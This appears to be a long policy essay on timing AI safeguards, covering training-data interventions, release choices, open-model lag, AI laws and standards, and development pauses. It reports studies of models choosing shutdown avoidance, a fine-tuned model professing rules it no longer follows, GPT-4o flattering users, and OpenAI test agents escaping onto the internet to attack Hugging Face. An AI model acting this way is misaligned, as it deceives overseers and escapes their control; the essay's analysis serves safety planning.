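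This result may not apply to a developer who has missed the start of pretraining. The models that started late in this experiment had been trained on no harmful text beforehand, so the results don't show what happens when a model spends the first 60 per cent of its training on unfiltered text. The models that started earlier also saw more safety material in total, although Sam and colleagues point out that more material did not consistently make a model safer.

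Tice and colleagues added synthetic articles, stories and papers about AI systems that behave well when the stakes are high to unfiltered training data. These documents made up about 1 per cent of the training text. They then gave the models situations with two possible actions, one of them harmful but tempting, such as avoiding shutdown. Before post-training, the added documents cut the share of harmful choices from 45 to 9 per cent. After post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the share of harmful choices was 9 per cent with the documents and 34 per cent without.

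Adding the documents late worked almost as well as including them throughout. Post-trained models that had seen them throughout chose the harmful action 13.2 per cent of the time, compared with 15.2 per cent for models that saw them only in a short extra stage at the end. That stage used 1 billion tokens, which implies about 40 chip-hours, compared with 20,000 for a new run. For a developer with a finished base model, avoiding a restart is worth the difference of two percentage points.

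In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found that teaching a model values worked better when it began at the start of pretraining. They wrote a set of values for an imagined assistant and inserted its short comments into about 10 per cent of the training documents. Some models trained on the comments from the start, others only in midtraining, the last part of pretraining. On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the added material, the models that started early made fewer harmful choices. The difference was about 4 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 19 points for one with 3 billion, which also trained on five times as much text. On a hard test of the written values, the early start added about 7 points for the smaller model and 14 for the larger.

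Against jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules), starting late worked as well as starting early, or slightly better. It therefore looks like developers can wait to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but they may need to start early to teach values that carry over to new situations.

The two studies differ on how much starting late reduces the effect on that second kind of behaviour. One possible reason is that many of the documents in Tice and colleagues' study described situations close to those in the test, although the effect also carried over to questions for which they had written no documents. Minder and colleagues' evidence that the gap widens comes from only two models, both far smaller than the leading ones, so extrapolating from 4 and 19 points to a frontier model would be a mistake.

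It makes sense for a developer to include such comments from the start of pretraining, even before knowing whether the early deadline is real. The comments added only 0.55 per cent to the training text, and models that saw them both early and late did well on tests of values and jailbreak resistance. A developer who left them out and later learned that the deadline was real would have to pay for a second pretraining run.

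### Post-training

Post-training is the last chance to change the model itself before anyone uses it. Its great advantage is that developers can repeat it without redoing pretraining. If a model refuses too little or too much, they can add examples and train it again. The safety examples account for a small part of the expense, but redoing the whole stage can now be expensive because some companies use about as much computing power for it as for pretraining.

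Mistakes at this stage can also undo earlier work. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) used models with up to 110 billion parameters, much closer to commercial size than those in the timing experiments. The researchers trained a model on 190 million tokens about a charter of fair rules in an invented world of trading ships. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter was also the most profitable choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

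The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the decisions (2 per cent) changed to favour profit over the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. But in conversation it described the rules correctly, and said it preferred them to profit, about as often as before. A developer who checked only what the model said would have missed the change.

Training also carried over poorly to rules that the fine-tuning examples never demonstrated. For two such rules, the largest model's compliance rose from 19 per cent without the charter documents to 53 per cent with them, which is still far from reliable. Baines and colleagues copied published methods and note that leading companies may use better ones. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on early training to cover gaps in post-training. It also means that behaviour has to be tested after the last change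 to the model, so the schedule needs time for those tests and for another round if the model fails.

Minder and colleagues found that refusals are easy to lose and to restore. After further training on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material, their models complied with between 20 and 60 per cent of harmful requests on one test, up from about 2 per cent. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples kept the figure at about 2 per cent. A company that controls its model can do this every time it retrains, but someone who has downloaded the weights may leave the safety examples out, deliberately or because they don't know about the problem.

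### Internal use

Once staff start using a model, some of the most useful safeguards are outside it, such as limits on which systems it can reach and programs that monitor what it does. Developers extended the monitoring of their internal AI agents in 2026 after testers found gaps in it. Adding such controls requires no retraining, but it doesn't undo what the model did in the weeks before they were switched on, so someone still has to find any faulty code that agents have already written into a company's systems.

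Security has the strictest deadline at this stage, because stealing a model's weights has much the same effect as publishing them. Even sharing the weights with a limited group can lead to a leak. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) notes that Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company made it available to researchers on request. After that, Meta could not restrict who had it.

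### Hosted release

Every request to a hosted model passes through computers that the developer or its partners control. Filters that check requests and answers are separate programs, so engineers can change them without retraining the model. The developer can require proof of identity before it unlocks a risky feature, and close accounts that misuse the feature. It can also change the model's standing instructions within hours or restore an earlier version of the model.

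On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users and encourage their anger or impulsive plans. The company says it changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April, began restoring the previous version on 28 April and needed about a day to finish. The episode lasted about four days, and OpenAI took roughly half that time to notice the problem. The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, although some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off.

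The repair was quick because a better version already existed and differed little from the faulty one. If a model acquired a dangerous skill in pretraining, the last version without that skill may be a generation older, and customers will have built products on the new one. The company can still withdraw the new model, but withdrawal gets more expensive each month. Filters are easier to add, though they let some attacks through.

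Hosting also makes data filtering less of a burden on legitimate users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without dangerous knowledge, then let approved researchers connect it to a database of the missing material. They found that filtered models can still use whatever information someone supplies. This weakness becomes useful when the company decides who may supply the information.

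### What open-weight release removes

A developer loses nearly all of these options once it publishes a model's weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can open a closed model later, but that publishing the weights is irreversible. Later fixes help only the users who choose to adopt them.

Correcting an open-weight model after release does much less to reduce misuse than to reduce accidents. Suppose a developer finds a flaw in such a model, publishes a corrected version, and 70 per cent of the businesses using the model switch to it. Accidents caused by the flaw might fall by about 70 per cent, but deliberate misuse would hardly fall, because the people responsible would keep the old version.

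So the safeguards in an open-weight model must be finished before release and must survive fine-tuning. Of the methods described above, filtering the training data comes closest to meeting both conditions. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should also set stricter limits on the dangerous abilities they will accept in an open model, because no later safeguard will reduce the risk. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, publishes open-weight models itself. This gives it a reason to favour rules that developers can accept, but it also makes the admission that release is irreversible more credible.

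Publishing a model's weights has benefits, including for safety, because outside researchers can examine its internal workings and defenders can run it on private data. Tse and colleagues also found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes losing control of AI more likely, as opposed to misuse and accidents. The case for delaying publication is therefore strongest for models that a few people could use to do great damage. A closed model can be opened later, so waiting six months for test results means forgoing six months of benefits, whereas publishing too early may cause irreversible harm.

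### How long a leading company's safeguards protect everyone else

A leading company's filter limits access to a dangerous skill only until a comparable open model appears. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that open models trail leading models by four to seven months in cyber skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. For AI abilities in general, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a gap of four to eight months, based on outside data.

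The lower figure in the cyber estimate comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, an open model that Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well on these tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. The main simulation has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in it as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker because there were fewer simulations than short tasks.

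The estimate may also slightly overstate the gap, because AISI did not try hard to get the best performance out of the open models. The closed models it covers were released up to February 2026. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances AISI had seen, and open developers may take longer to match those. Planners should use four to seven months as a starting point and allow for a wider range.

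Suppose a closed model acquires a dangerous skill, and its developer has a perfect filter from the first day. If an open model acquires the same skill four to seven months later and all attackers switch to it immediately, the filter prevents 17 to 29 per cent of the misuse that would otherwise occur over two years. If the filter arrives three months late, it prevents only 4 to 17 per cent.

When the gap shrinks, late safeguards lose the largest share of their value. At the middle of the old range, eight months, a filter that was three months late still gave five months of protection. At the middle of the new range, five and a half months, the same filter gives two and a half. Shortening the gap by less than a third therefore halves the protection from the late filter.

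These figures assume that every attacker switches. If half never do, a filter in place from the start prevents 58 to 65 per cent of misuse over the two years. One reason some might not switch, according to Tse and colleagues, is that running the largest open models takes a lot of computing power and skill. But price is not much of an obstacle. At the developers' advertised rates, one of AISI's long test runs cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two being open models. The open models' own safeguards also did little to hinder AISI's tests.

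Restricting access to a model can also keep it from defenders. ORF Middle East reports that only a few hundred approved organisations can use the American models with the strongest cyber capabilities, and that nobody deciding whom to approve can know who will be attacked next. It argues that open models may be the only realistic basis for AI-assisted defence in the near term for most other organisations and governments.

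Filters at the leading companies are still worth having. Open models lack the newest and most dangerous skills, so a filter updated for each release protects against several months' worth of progress. For any particular skill, however, that protection ends once open models catch up, and safeguards outside the model are then needed.

### Protection from outside the model

Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as any change in society that reduces the harm from an AI capability without limiting the capability or its spread. They argue that limits on models become harder to maintain as training gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

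Their framework identifies three points at which to intervene in a harmful use of AI: the attempt, its first success, and the resulting damage.

| Measure | What it reduces | AI-written emails that trick staff into giving access | AI-aided attacks on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Attempts | Make staff contact details harder to find | Agree with other countries to pursue attackers |
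| Defend | Attempts that succeed | Train staff and restrict access to sensitive files | Use AI to find and fix flaws first |
| Remedy | Damage after a success | Keep false documents among the real ones | Install backup power in hospitals and rehearse restarting the grid |

The effects of measures at different points multiply. If one measure halves the number of attempts, another stops half of those that remain, and a third halves the damage from each success, only an eighth of the original harm is left, so no single measure has to be very good. The measures don't depend on which model the attacker used, so they work against stolen and open-weight models as well as hosted ones.

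The framework is a way of generating options, and Bernardi and colleagues say they have not assessed whether their examples are worthwhile. They recommend a repeating cycle in which governments and companies assess a risk, choose a response, carry it out and measure whether it worked. Each round takes time, and they cite smoking as a warning because it took decades to bring under control after its harms were widely understood.

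### Using the lag to prepare

The delay before open models catch up with closed ones gives society some time to adapt. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this delay an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. When a closed model first shows a dangerous skill, everyone learns what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Toner argues that a given level of AI ability quickly becomes cheap to run. An ability that first requires one of the world's best computing clusters may run on a good gaming computer a couple of years later. Keeping it from everyone would then mean watching everyone who owns such a computer, which would be oppressive and would probably fail. Toner therefore favors delaying open release modestly and making a large effort to prepare in the meantime. Possible measures include helping power and water companies improve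 their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment for a pandemic.

Four to seven months may be too short for most of this. Owners can take much of that time to apply patches, and Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* and Lawfare both find that new models have sped up finding software flaws more than fixing them. Lawfare still argues that restricting access at first can provide valuable time.

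The objection is correct for anyone who waits for the skill to appear. The latest useful start date for an adaptation measure is the date a closed model first shows the skill, plus the lag before a comparable open model appears, minus the time the measure takes to implement. Suppose forecasters expect a dangerous skill in January 2028 and a comparable open model between May and August of that year. A six-month training programme for hospital computer staff could start as late as November 2027, or February 2028 if the lag is long. A two-year programme to rebuild the hospitals' networks should have started between May and August 2026.

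For large projects, better forecasting adds more time than a longer lag. Toner lists it as one of two ways to extend the buffer, along with delaying wide availability. Two extra months of lag give a two-year programme two more months, whereas a credible forecast 18 months ahead gives it 18. *Deep Ignorance* quotes a Google DeepMind report that warned of a critical level of ability within "the next few months", which is useful notice for a filter but far too little for a network. The largest projects have to begin on weaker evidence, so they should be ones that would be worthwhile anyway, such as backup power for hospitals, which helps in a storm as well as in a cyberattack.

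*Beyond the Binary* (2026) makes a similar case for starting now, while threats from open-weight models are still fairly limited. The work would still be useful if it missed the date, because the open model will remain available. If attackers used the model at a steady rate for five years, the two-year programme could begin as late as January 2028 and still cover 67 to 72 per cent of that period. But it would not help against an attack in the first months, and a single attack with a biological weapon could cause most of the harm.

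Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly and several new threats arrive together. Toner also limits the argument to people misusing AI. Societies have long experience of adapting to criminals with dangerous tools but none of dealing with machines more capable than humans, and Toner is much less hopeful that they could adapt to such machines. Loss of control could begin during internal use, so developers have to build safeguards against it into training, testing and monitoring before they use the model internally.

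## How long AI laws, standards and new researchers take to have an effect

A developer can add a filter to a hosted model within days, but passing a law that requires one takes a year or more. California took about a year to bring in a narrow law on the most powerful AI models. The European Union will take more than six and a half years to bring in its duties for AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, partly because the technical standards behind the rules are late. The table measures the time from the first published bill to the day the duties apply.

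| Rules | First bill | Final approval | Duties apply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU bans, e.g. on social scoring | April 2021 | May 2024 | February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| EU duties for high-risk uses | April 2021 | May 2024 | December 2027 (originally August 2026) | 6 years 7 months |
| EU duties for AI in regulated products | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2028 (originally August 2027) | 7 years 3 months |
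| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 1 year 10 months |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and regulates others according to their risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring among the high-risk uses. Companies that make such systems must manage the risks, keep logs and make sure people can oversee the system.

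The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, a little over three years after the Commission proposed it. Its high-risk duties will take twice as long to apply, counting from the proposal.

The rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, took effect comparatively quickly because legislators added them to a bill already under discussion. They began to apply two years and eight months after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A new bill moving at the Act's pace would have taken until early 2027.

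### How late standards delayed duties that were already law

The Act sets goals, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, and leaves the technical detail to standards. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following it meets the corresponding duty. A company can comply without a standard, but has to work out for itself what will satisfy the authorities.

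In May 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver AI standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists the ten areas the request covered, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.

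By October 2026 only one of the standards had legal effect. It is EN 18286, which tells companies how to organise quality management.

| Step for EN 18286 | Date | Months since the request |
|---|---|---|
| Commission requests standards | May 2023 | 0 |
| Committee has adopted the project | September 2024 | 16 |
| CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard | July 2026 | 38 |
| Standard gains legal effect | October 2026 | 41 |

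The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) gives the second date, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives the last two. More than a third of the 41 months had passed before the committee took on the project.

The delay was predictable. In 2024, slides from CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, the committee in charge, already gave 2026 as the publication date for its standards on risk management and data, and three to five years as the usual time for such work. Three to five years from May 2023 is May 2026 to May 2028, so a planner who checked the schedule against past cases would have expected trouble with duties due in August 2026.

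If a standard takes 41 months and companies then need a year to apply it, work had to start by March 2022 for the duties to begin on time. The Commission made its request 14 months later. The duties are now due to begin in December 2027, so companies that need a year should have the remaining standards by now, but most are unfinished.

A law that depends on many parts cannot take full effect until the last part is ready. If each of ten standards had an 80 per cent chance of arriving on time, and the delays were independent, there would be an 11 per cent chance of all ten being on time. Delays within one committee tend to occur together, so the true chance is probably higher, but when one standard is late, most of the others will be late too. Finishing the Act six months sooner would have helped little, but having more people draft standards in 2023 might have helped a lot.

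CEN and CENELEC eventually sped up their work on standards. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the acceleration as an exceptional, temporary measure and says the committee will start preparing a revision as soon as the standards are published.

### What the postponement costs

On 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties for high-risk AI were due to apply, an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them by 16 months. It postponed duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year. Its preamble cites delays in standards, guidance and setting up national authorities, so finishing the standards on time might not have prevented the postponement.

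In November 2025, the Commission proposed that the duties wait until standards and other support were ready, as the ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains. The final law sets fixed dates instead. Fixed dates are better for planning because companies know when to be ready, and they give nobody a reason to delay drafting the standards.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Her paper *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only gained time. People who find the duties too heavy and people who find them urgent can both accept that the EU has only gained time, since 16 more months will not change what companies have to do.

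The delay also has a lasting effect. If a company has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the high-risk duties begin, it can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. Suppose companies launch 300 high-risk systems a year and sell each one unchanged for three years. The postponement would then exempt another 400 systems, some of which would be on sale until late 2030. The real effect may be smaller, because companies revise AI software more often than carmakers redesign cars.

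The EU can also act quickly. The same amending law bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. That ban took effect on 2 December 2026, less than five months after the law was signed and about a year after the Commission proposed the amendments. Companies did not need a European standard to know what they had to stop selling.

### Faster laws in California and New York

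SB 53, California's law on frontier AI models, took effect just under a year after it was introduced. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*, a senator introduced the bill on 7 January 2025, the legislature passed it on 13 September, and it came into force on 1 January 2026.

The count leaves out an earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, which the same senator, Scott Wiener, introduced in February 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The first duty therefore took effect 23 months after the first bill was introduced.

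SB 53 took effect quickly mainly because it requires less. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and that its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but they can describe their own methods without waiting for a committee to agree on the right ones. They must also publish a report before releasing each new model, report serious incidents within 15 days, and not punish whistleblowers.

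SB 53 leaves out most of SB 1047's design rules. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, have protections in place before training began, and pay for independent audits every year. Under SB 53, the public can learn that a company's safeguards are weak, but the law does not require the company to strengthen them. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the top group.

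Its reporting rules may also start too late for irreversible harms. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, says that developers must report a theft of model weights if it results in death or injury. By then the thief already has the weights, so it is too late to secure them. The Future of Privacy Forum gives a wider list of incidents, including a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards, but it too counts tampering with a model only if it causes serious harm.

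In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI omitted safeguards during testing, broke its own internal policies and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told the company. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in tests. SB 53 had been in force for six months when the attack happened, but the front page of the complaint cites older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

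The complaint also shows how disclosure can help. Part of the state's case is that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, and it is easier to hold a company to commitments it has published. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American think tank AEI, calls required transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That seems right for the first year or two. But if a single badly secured test could cause the harm, a state also needs the power to require better security, which SB 53 does not provide.

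The limit of 10²⁶ operations could go out of date too. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, a model that needed 6 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025 would need 2 × 10²⁶ in 2026 and fall below the limit in 2027. California's technology department can recommend a new definition, but only the legislature can adopt it.

New York's RAISE Act takes longer to come into force, although Governor Kathy Hochul signed it less than three months after SB 53 became law. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the signed version closely follows California's law and requires less of developers than the bill the legislature passed that summer. Hochul signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the duties begin on 1 January 2027.

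New York needed some of that time to build an office that can write rules and oversee companies. The office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The state's attorney general announced a separate enforcement team on 17 November, about six weeks before the law applies (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Estimates of implementation time should include the time needed to set up oversight and enforcement, because a law may have little effect if nobody checks compliance.

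Congress could also override state AI laws. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, published a draft bill that would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If a state law would otherwise be useful for five years, and such a bill has a 30 per cent chance of passing at the start of that period, the expected loss is 0.9 years, or 18 per cent of the law's value.

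### International inspection

International agreements take much longer, especially if governments must admit foreign inspectors. In November 1945, the United States, Britain and Canada called for inspections to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. An American plan for an international authority failed the next year because the Soviet Union would not accept it. President Eisenhower proposed a more modest agency in December 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. Its inspectors made their first visits in 1962.

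| Milestone | Year | Years since the first proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First IAEA inspections, at a few sites | 1962 | 17 |
| First agreement covering all of a country's nuclear material | 1972 | 26 |
| Stronger powers to look for undeclared sites | 1997 | 52 |

Governments agreed to the stronger powers only after inspectors found in 1991 that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. It took 17 to 26 years to establish working inspections of declared sites, and about twice as long to establish inspections designed to catch a country determined to cheat.

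AI negotiators could copy much of this work, so these figures are probably too high for a new agreement. But even the fastest stretch, from Eisenhower's speech to the first inspections, took more than eight years. Under any of the forecasts discussed earlier, an effort that starts from nothing and moves at that pace may well come too late.

Technical preparation can start before a treaty is signed. In 1976 governments set up a group of scientists to work out how to detect secret nuclear tests. The group ran three large trials of a worldwide network for sharing earthquake data before countries signed a test ban in 1996. The treaty has still not come into force, but its monitoring network detected all six of North Korea's tests.

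Researchers could do the same for AI by developing ways to check what a data centre is computing without exposing trade secrets, trying them out at companies that volunteer, training inspectors and drafting model agreements. Only governments can decide which sites inspectors may enter, which countries must take part and what happens to those that cheat.

Suppose negotiations take four years, developing methods takes four and training inspectors takes one, for a total of nine years if done one after another. If researchers finish their part during the negotiations, inspections can start after about four years. But most of this preparation may be wasted. If it costs £50 million and the chance of an agreement is 10 per cent, the cost is £500 million for each agreement that starts five years sooner. That is cheap if inspections would prevent a catastrophe, but not if countries could easily hide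 the work that matters.

### Training new researchers

Training programmes are a fair guide to how long it takes to become a safety researcher. MATS, one of the largest, pairs trainees with experienced researchers for about three months, and many then continue for another six. In a survey it published in 2024, 78 per cent of the former trainees who replied were working on AI safety. The share among all former trainees may be lower, since people who had left the field had less reason to reply.

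The other figures in this table are rough guesses.

| Stage | Student | Mid-career machine-learning engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the basics of AI safety | 4 months | 2 months |
| Applying and waiting for a place | 4 months | 3 months |
| Training programme | 9 months | 3 months |
| Finding a job | 3 months | 2 months |
| Becoming productive in it | 4 months | 2 months |
| Total | 24 months | 12 months |

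A student who takes a doctorate first needs about five more years. Some trainees publish useful research while still training, so a student's first contribution may come after about a year.

With ten years left before deployment, a student who takes two years to train can do eight years of useful work. If 78 per cent of trainees stay in the field, the average is 6.2 years per trainee. With three years left it is about 0.8 years, and with one year left it is zero. Training also takes up mentors' time. If each trainee needs a tenth of a year of a mentor's time, recruiting a student with one year left slightly reduces the total amount of safety work.

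On the equal mix of forecasts used earlier, a student recruited in January 2027 has a 60 per cent chance of becoming productive before AI outperforms human experts at virtually everything, and a mid-career engineer has a 70 per cent chance. On the early view, the figures are 40 and 50 per cent. The engineer's relative advantage is larger when the deadline is closer, which is a good reason for funders who expect short timelines to fund career changes before student groups.

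Longer lead times are more valuable partly because new researchers can train others. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety and that their number was growing by roughly 20 to 30 per cent a year. At 25 per cent, there would be 1,375 after one year and about 10,200 after ten. Money spent on mentors and training programmes therefore changes little in the first year, when people who are already trained will do most of the work.

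Moving existing experts into safety work is much faster than training new ones, which matters if only a year is left before deployment. A security engineer at an AI company already has the skills and access to start monitoring the company's agents within weeks.

### Whether short deadlines make slow work pointless

Someone who expects dangerous AI by the end of 2027 may conclude that nobody should start on a law, a standard or a training programme now, and the dates above partly support this. A European standard begun today that took as long as EN 18286 would gain legal effect in May 2030, and an inspection agency would come even later.

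One reply is that people use early drafts after a crisis. SB 1047 failed, but it gave legislators a text to cut down, and SB 53 followed within months. In the earlier example, a finished draft became law six months after a disaster, while starting from scratch took two years. If there is a 50 per cent chance of a serious but recoverable incident that leaves at least six months to act, and a 15 per cent chance of one that leaves at least two years, having such a draft raises the chance of passing the law in time by up to 35 percentage points. This supports writing drafts early, since they take little effort, but the argument fails if the first serious incident can't be recovered from.

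Deadlines may also slip. On the equal mix, a four-year project that starts in January 2027 is better than a one-year project if it would prevent more than 1.6 times as much harm. On the early view, it would have to prevent 2.5 times as much. Many laws and institutions could prevent that much more harm because they affect every company at once.

In standards, treaties and training, each step has to wait for the one before, so starting a year later usually means finishing a year later. People who favour urgent work answer that if the deadline is late, there will be time to start the slow work later. That is true of work that more money can speed up, but much less true of these three.

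Rules can govern later models even if they miss the first dangerous one, but how much this helps depends on the harm. If dangerous models will be in use for ten years and a law takes effect after two, it can still cover 80 per cent of the period. That share is a reasonable estimate for fraud or unfair hiring, where each case does its own damage. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the first model causes an irreversible disaster before the law takes effect, the expected share falls to 56 per cent.

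The objection is therefore a good reason to reject some slow projects, but not all slow work. It is strongest against a project that produces nothing until it is finished and addresses a harm that could happen only once. Before funding a slow project, a funder should ask what useful results it would have produced if it stopped after a year. A draft law, a tested inspection method or ten retrained engineers would still be useful, but an unfinished application to start a standard would not.

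## What delaying AI development or using AI researchers can still gain

A safety project that would finish too late may still succeed if developers delay the AI system it is meant for, or if AI does some of the remaining work. AI companies are trying both in late 2026. Both gain less time than they appear to, because a six-week pause may postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days, and AI that speeds up safety research speeds up capabilities research too.

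### Greenblatt's five plans

The time safety researchers get depends largely on who is willing to slow down AI development. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt set out five plans, ordered by the political support they need, in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025).

| Plan | Who backs safety work | Time gained | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, acting together | About 10 years | Heavy spending on safety while AI advances slowly and under control |
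| B | The US government | 1–3 years | A concentrated safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months, its lead over rivals | A quick and possibly clumsy handover of safety work to AI |
| D | A small team inside a company | Less than under Plan C | The team uses limited computing power to get research out of AI and prepare a handover |
| E | Almost nobody | Little or none | Supporters try to build political will |

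Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E, with the other plans in between. The difference is 68 percentage points for about ten extra years of lead time, or roughly 7 points per year.

The early years probably gain more than that average and the later ones less, because researchers tend to solve the easier problems first. For example, removing 21 per cent of the remaining risk each year would lower it from 75 to 7 per cent in ten years, with a drop of 16 points in the first year and only 2 in the tenth.

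These percentages are one person's judgements, and the result depends heavily on them. If the risk under Plan A were 20 per cent, the average gain would fall to 5.5 points a year. The plans differ in how hard people try as well as in how long they have, so time cannot account for all 68 points. Moving from Plan E to Plan D requires a few people with some computing power inside a company, and hardly any delay. Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into making Plans C and D work better, which gives companies' staff and leaders a large role.

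### The delays of late 2026

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January or later, because of safety and security concerns. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research that would make later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that the company calls this wait an experiment and that it could grow over time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days.

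Several forecasters have estimated how long such measures would delay dangerous AI. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimates for all three measures. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, consider a stricter measure that would let companies use at most 15 per cent of their computing power for capabilities research.

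| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
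| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 15% cap on computing power | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

Gould and Bostock's results fit Lifland's well, but this is weak evidence that either is right, because both come from the AI Futures Project's model of takeoff, the period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. Larsen and Dean also published their estimate, which they call rough, through the Project. If the model is wrong about how much AI helps researchers, all these estimated delays are likely to be wrong in the same direction.

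Lifland's figures are medians with wide ranges around them. The figures for the 60–90-day wait rest on the generous assumption that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. Lifland also thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay.

### Why a pause and the delay it causes differ

Delaying one pretraining run has little effect because researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime. A run delayed six weeks, from November to January, can use the improvements made in those weeks, so it should produce a more capable model than it would have in November. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) gives this build-up of unused improvements as a reason to restrict the use of a new model without stopping the training of the next one.

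A waiting period has more effect because it applies again with each new model. But research continues during each wait, using the previous model. The time lost in one wait is roughly

delay = length of wait × (1 − old speed ÷ new speed)

where the speeds are how fast research goes with the old model and with the new one.

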